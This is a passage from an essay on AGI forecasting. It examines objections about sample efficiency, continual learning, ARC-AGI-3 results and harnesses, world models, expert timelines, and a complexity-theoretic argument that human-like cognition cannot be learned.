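Zador responds to the comparison with children by arguing that evolution has already done part of their learning. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, takes a similar view. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he called pretraining a "crappy" kind of evolution. But the genome has room only for useful biases and a good learning rule, not for a large store of facts. If people learn efficiently because of that inherited rule, AI still lacks it. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel a month later that evolution may explain how easily people learn to see and move. He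 doubted that it explains how they learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

But AGI might not need to learn from as little experience as people do, as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on a Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay. He expects developers to build practice environments, spend more compute on learning from scarce feedback, and train a model once before deploying many copies. If an AI needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job that takes a person a year, a million copies working in parallel would collect those 1,000 years of experience in about nine hours.

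This would work for customer service, where a million similar conversations can go on at once. It would not work for running a large company, because there are few large companies and the results of a decision can take years to appear. The objection is strongest for jobs like that and weaker for AI research, where many experiments are quick to repeat. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people do. If he is right, automated researchers could work on improving sample efficiency.

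Greenblatt thinks that a program that learned as much as a person does from the same data and computation could become vastly superhuman almost at once, because the largest training runs already use far more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime. So even if an objector is right that this ability is missing, AGI could follow soon after its discovery.

### Learning on the job

A language model normally stops learning when its developer releases it. Its weights stay fixed, and anything it picks up from a user exists only in its context, the text it can refer to while it works. Developers keep the weights fixed partly because training a network on new material tends to damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Storing separate weights for each user would also take far more memory than using one set for millions of users. A fixed model is also easier to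 test before release than one that keeps changing.

In the same June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Dwarkesh Patel argued that this inability to learn from practice will delay AGI. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and drafting essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, but was more bothered that they didn't improve with practice the way his human editors had. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

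AGI needs some way to build up experience, because people take months to learn many of the jobs it would have to do, but this doesn't necessarily require changing its weights. Developers already give models long contexts, files for notes, and compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. Patel found that the summaries lost important details. A coding assistant would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for it.

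These substitutes were working better by 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays a more ambitious example from Anthropic, in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system.

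Eight days is still much shorter than the months Patel has in mind. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which someone reading 90,000 words per working day would finish in just over eight days. After that, a model has to rely on summaries and files, and it can't always predict which details will matter later. An operating system may also be an unusually easy case, because the code records most of the information the agents need, whereas a video editor's sense of what an audience likes is harder to write down.

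Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Replying to his essay, an *AI 2027* contributor gave even odds for the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to speed up the discovery of how to do it. His scenario starts with a crude method in which developers retrain a model every week, and later every day, on data that includes its own work. Greenblatt instead argued that people seem to learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same. He thinks current systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each result, but that these are differences of degree and are already shrinking.

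In December 2025, Patel wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning within a year, but thought reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He also posed a dilemma, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), about companies paying to train models in skills such as using Excel. If models will soon learn such skills on the job, the training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But a company that expected models to learn on the job in 2028 would still have good reason to sell one that can use Excel in 2026, so its spending is weak evidence of its timelines. Patel's own forecast is a better guide to how much the objection should delay expectations of AGI. Someone who accepts his whole argument should doubt forecasts of AGI in 2027, but not necessarily forecasts for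 the early 2030s.

### Solving unfamiliar problems

Critics have often said that AI handles only problems like those in its training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation runs as a test of this claim. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on earlier ones.

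The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap slightly above the human standard. An AI that finishes every level but takes three times as many actions as people scores only 11%. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished all its levels. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

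The table gives scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different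 harnesses. On a like-for-like basis, scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% over the six months.

Memory accounts for much of the remaining gap. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", 34 percentage points above its best score with the Standard harness. Some older models may also have been closer to solving the games than their scores suggested. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happens in the game. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and the public games are easier. A harness designed around particular games can also fail on others. In ARC Prize's own tests, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to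 97% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. That makes sense for comparing models, but the score with memory features seems more relevant to forecasting what AI can do at work, since an employer would switch those features on.

The results are evidence against the view that this ability was far off. In January, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that success would require new capabilities in exploration, planning, memory and choosing goals. In March, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) concluded from a preview of the games that even systems good at static puzzles lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence. The foundation had also expected AI to need many more actions than people, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions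 than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

Earlier versions of the benchmark followed a similar course. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, stayed below 20% until 2024. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and the winner of that year's competition scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the model had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. If a sceptic now names another ability that AI fails to show on a test, the low score alone is not a good enough reason to expect a long delay.

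This record may not generalise far, because developers may train models on large numbers of similar puzzles, which would make unfamiliar problems familiar. The foundation thinks this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two versions of the benchmark. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. Outsiders can't easily tell how much comparable practice Astra had.

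The games are also small and tidy. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, every game has a definite end, and a person can finish one in about 20 minutes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls the benchmark the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Failing such a test is strong evidence that a system is not AGI, but passing it is much weaker evidence that it is. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its games do not test whether a system can choose a worthwhile research question or learn a profession over several months.

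### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, who trained the handwriting network of 1989 and later led AI research at Meta, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed building AI around a world model, which predicts how the world will change if the system takes some action, so that the system can compare plans before acting. He thinks the model should predict abstract features of a scene instead of every detail, because details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree are impossible to predict and unnecessary.

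LeCun gives two further arguments in his talks. One is that text carries too little information. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her two million optic nerve fibres each carry about a byte per second, she has received:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much data as there is in the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The other argument is that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, its chance of writing 500 tokens without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or under 1%.

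The first argument would weaken the objection about sample efficiency, because if a four-year-old has already received as much data as a language model, she is not learning from unusually little. But most of what she sees is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk and reason, so people evidently don't need that much visual data to become intelligent. Blind children do, however, learn about the world through touch, sound and movement.

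The second argument assumes that a mistake is permanent, but models trained to reason can notice an error and go back, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to do. If LeCun's formula held for tasks that take many thousands of tokens, models would almost never complete them, yet they now complete many. Reliability on long tasks is still a problem, but a much less severe one than the formula implies.

Language models may also be able to build a kind of world model. ARC Prize reports that Astra used its own compact notation to record how unfamiliar games worked, listing objects, their positions and what each control did. This is good evidence against the claim that a system trained largely on text can't model anything new. LeCun could fairly reply that a grid game with fixed rules is far simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

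Robots provide a more direct test. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times. Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 27.6%, and Astra scored 29.8%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that the new model also controls physical robots better on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, from PYMNTS, reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. One failure in 25 is a lot for a factory, and sorting parts is a narrow job. Even so, progress this fast makes it hard to argue that models of this kind can't learn to act in the physical world.

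AGI as defined here only has to do cognitive work, so it does not need a body, but it does need to understand physical things well enough to plan an experiment or spot a dangerous design. LeCun's objection is therefore about something AGI probably requires, though language models may already have the beginnings of it. His own dates are not especially late. In October 2024 he said that human-level AI, which he thought needed a different architecture, would take "several years if not a decade".

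### How long would new ideas take?

Sutskever and Karpathy also think that AGI needs ideas beyond today's methods. In the interview with Patel of 25 November 2025, Sutskever said that AI was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but will probably have a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. This would explain, he suggested, why models do so well on tests and then make elementary mistakes at work.

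In an interview published on 17 October 2025, Karpathy listed several things that AI agents lacked, including continual learning and reliable computer use. He considered these problems tractable but difficult, and thought fixing them would take about a decade.

The table sets these forecasts beside Patel's and LeCun's. The last column converts each answer into calendar years.

| Person | What is missing | Date of forecast | When they expect it |
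|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | World models and planning | October 2024 | By about 2034 |
| Patel | Learning on the job as well as a person | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 |
| Karpathy | Several abilities, including continual learning | October 2025 | About 2035 |
| Sutskever | Learning and generalising as well as a person | November 2025 | 2030 to 2045 |

None of these people expects the missing ability to take longer than about twenty years, and Karpathy's estimate of a decade is usually considered a short timeline. Their views count heavily against confidence that AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2028, but give little support for expecting it after 2050.

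The dates are mostly intuitions, however. Karpathy said that his came from long experience of how slowly problems in the field are solved, which is useful evidence but hard to check. Both interviews took place before the ARC-AGI-3 results. Sutskever could attribute those results to heavy practice, like the first student's, and the games can't rule that out. A better test of his view would be a field in which developers have not trained models heavily. If AI learned such a field from about as much instruction as a person needs, it would be hard to argue that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

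### A proof that learning cannot work

Iris van Rooij and colleagues make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. If the proof applied to AGI, progress on the abilities above would not help developers who rely on learning.

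Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method and can sample as many examples of human behaviour as she has time to process. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that does slightly better than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation that takes *n* bits to describe, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in that situation, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly as *n* grows. Her method also doesn't have to work every time.

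The proof connects this task to a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard:

1. Someone supplies examples made up of inputs and yes-or-no answers. They promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing.
2. The problem is to tell which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard, so an efficient solution would also solve a huge class of problems that most experts believe have none.
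3. Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient method that worked on any source of examples. She could run it on these ones and test the resulting program on new examples.
4. If the program beat guessing, a short predictor would have to exist, and if it didn't, probably none would. She would have solved the hard problem.

So unless those experts are wrong, no efficient method can learn from every source of examples that a computer could efficiently generate.

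Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the examples in the hard problem can come from any source, including codes designed to be unbreakable, and that van Rooij and colleagues did not show that human behaviour is as difficult to learn as those codes. Human behaviour is only one possible source, and it is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess. Guerzhoy compares their argument to calling one particular puzzle unsolvable because no fast method solves every puzzle of that kind.

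He also points out that the proof would work equally well if "human cognition" were replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", which networks learned to do in 2012 with help from the inductive bias of convolution. The same reasoning would even imply that learning whether a picture is mostly dark or mostly bright is intractable.

A defender could answer that people can carry out any algorithm, so some of their behaviour must be impossible to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can run an arbitrary algorithm in their head. People who use pen and paper write down intermediate steps, which would make learning easier if the data included them. He accepts that nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret key, but AGI doesn't require this.

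Language models provide another reason to doubt that the theorem applies. Dr Ingenia only had to beat chance slightly, and writing is a kind of human behaviour that language models predict far better than chance. With a loss of 1.97, Chinchilla typically gives the token a person wrote a probability of about 14% (e⁻¹·⁹⁷), while random guessing among tens of thousands of tokens would give less than 0.01%. Van Rooij and colleagues could object that their theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, not performance at one size. That is true, but the theorem therefore doesn't specify a size at which learning would become impractical, so a forecaster can't use it to show that AGI lies beyond that size.

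Guerzhoy says a proof that human-like cognition cannot be learned would need a precise definition of "human-like" and would have to allow for learners whose built-in biases suit the problem. Children presumably have such biases, since they learn to behave like the people around them without solving any NP-hard problem. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like cognition is learnable, and the theorem leaves open whether developers can give a network good enough biases.
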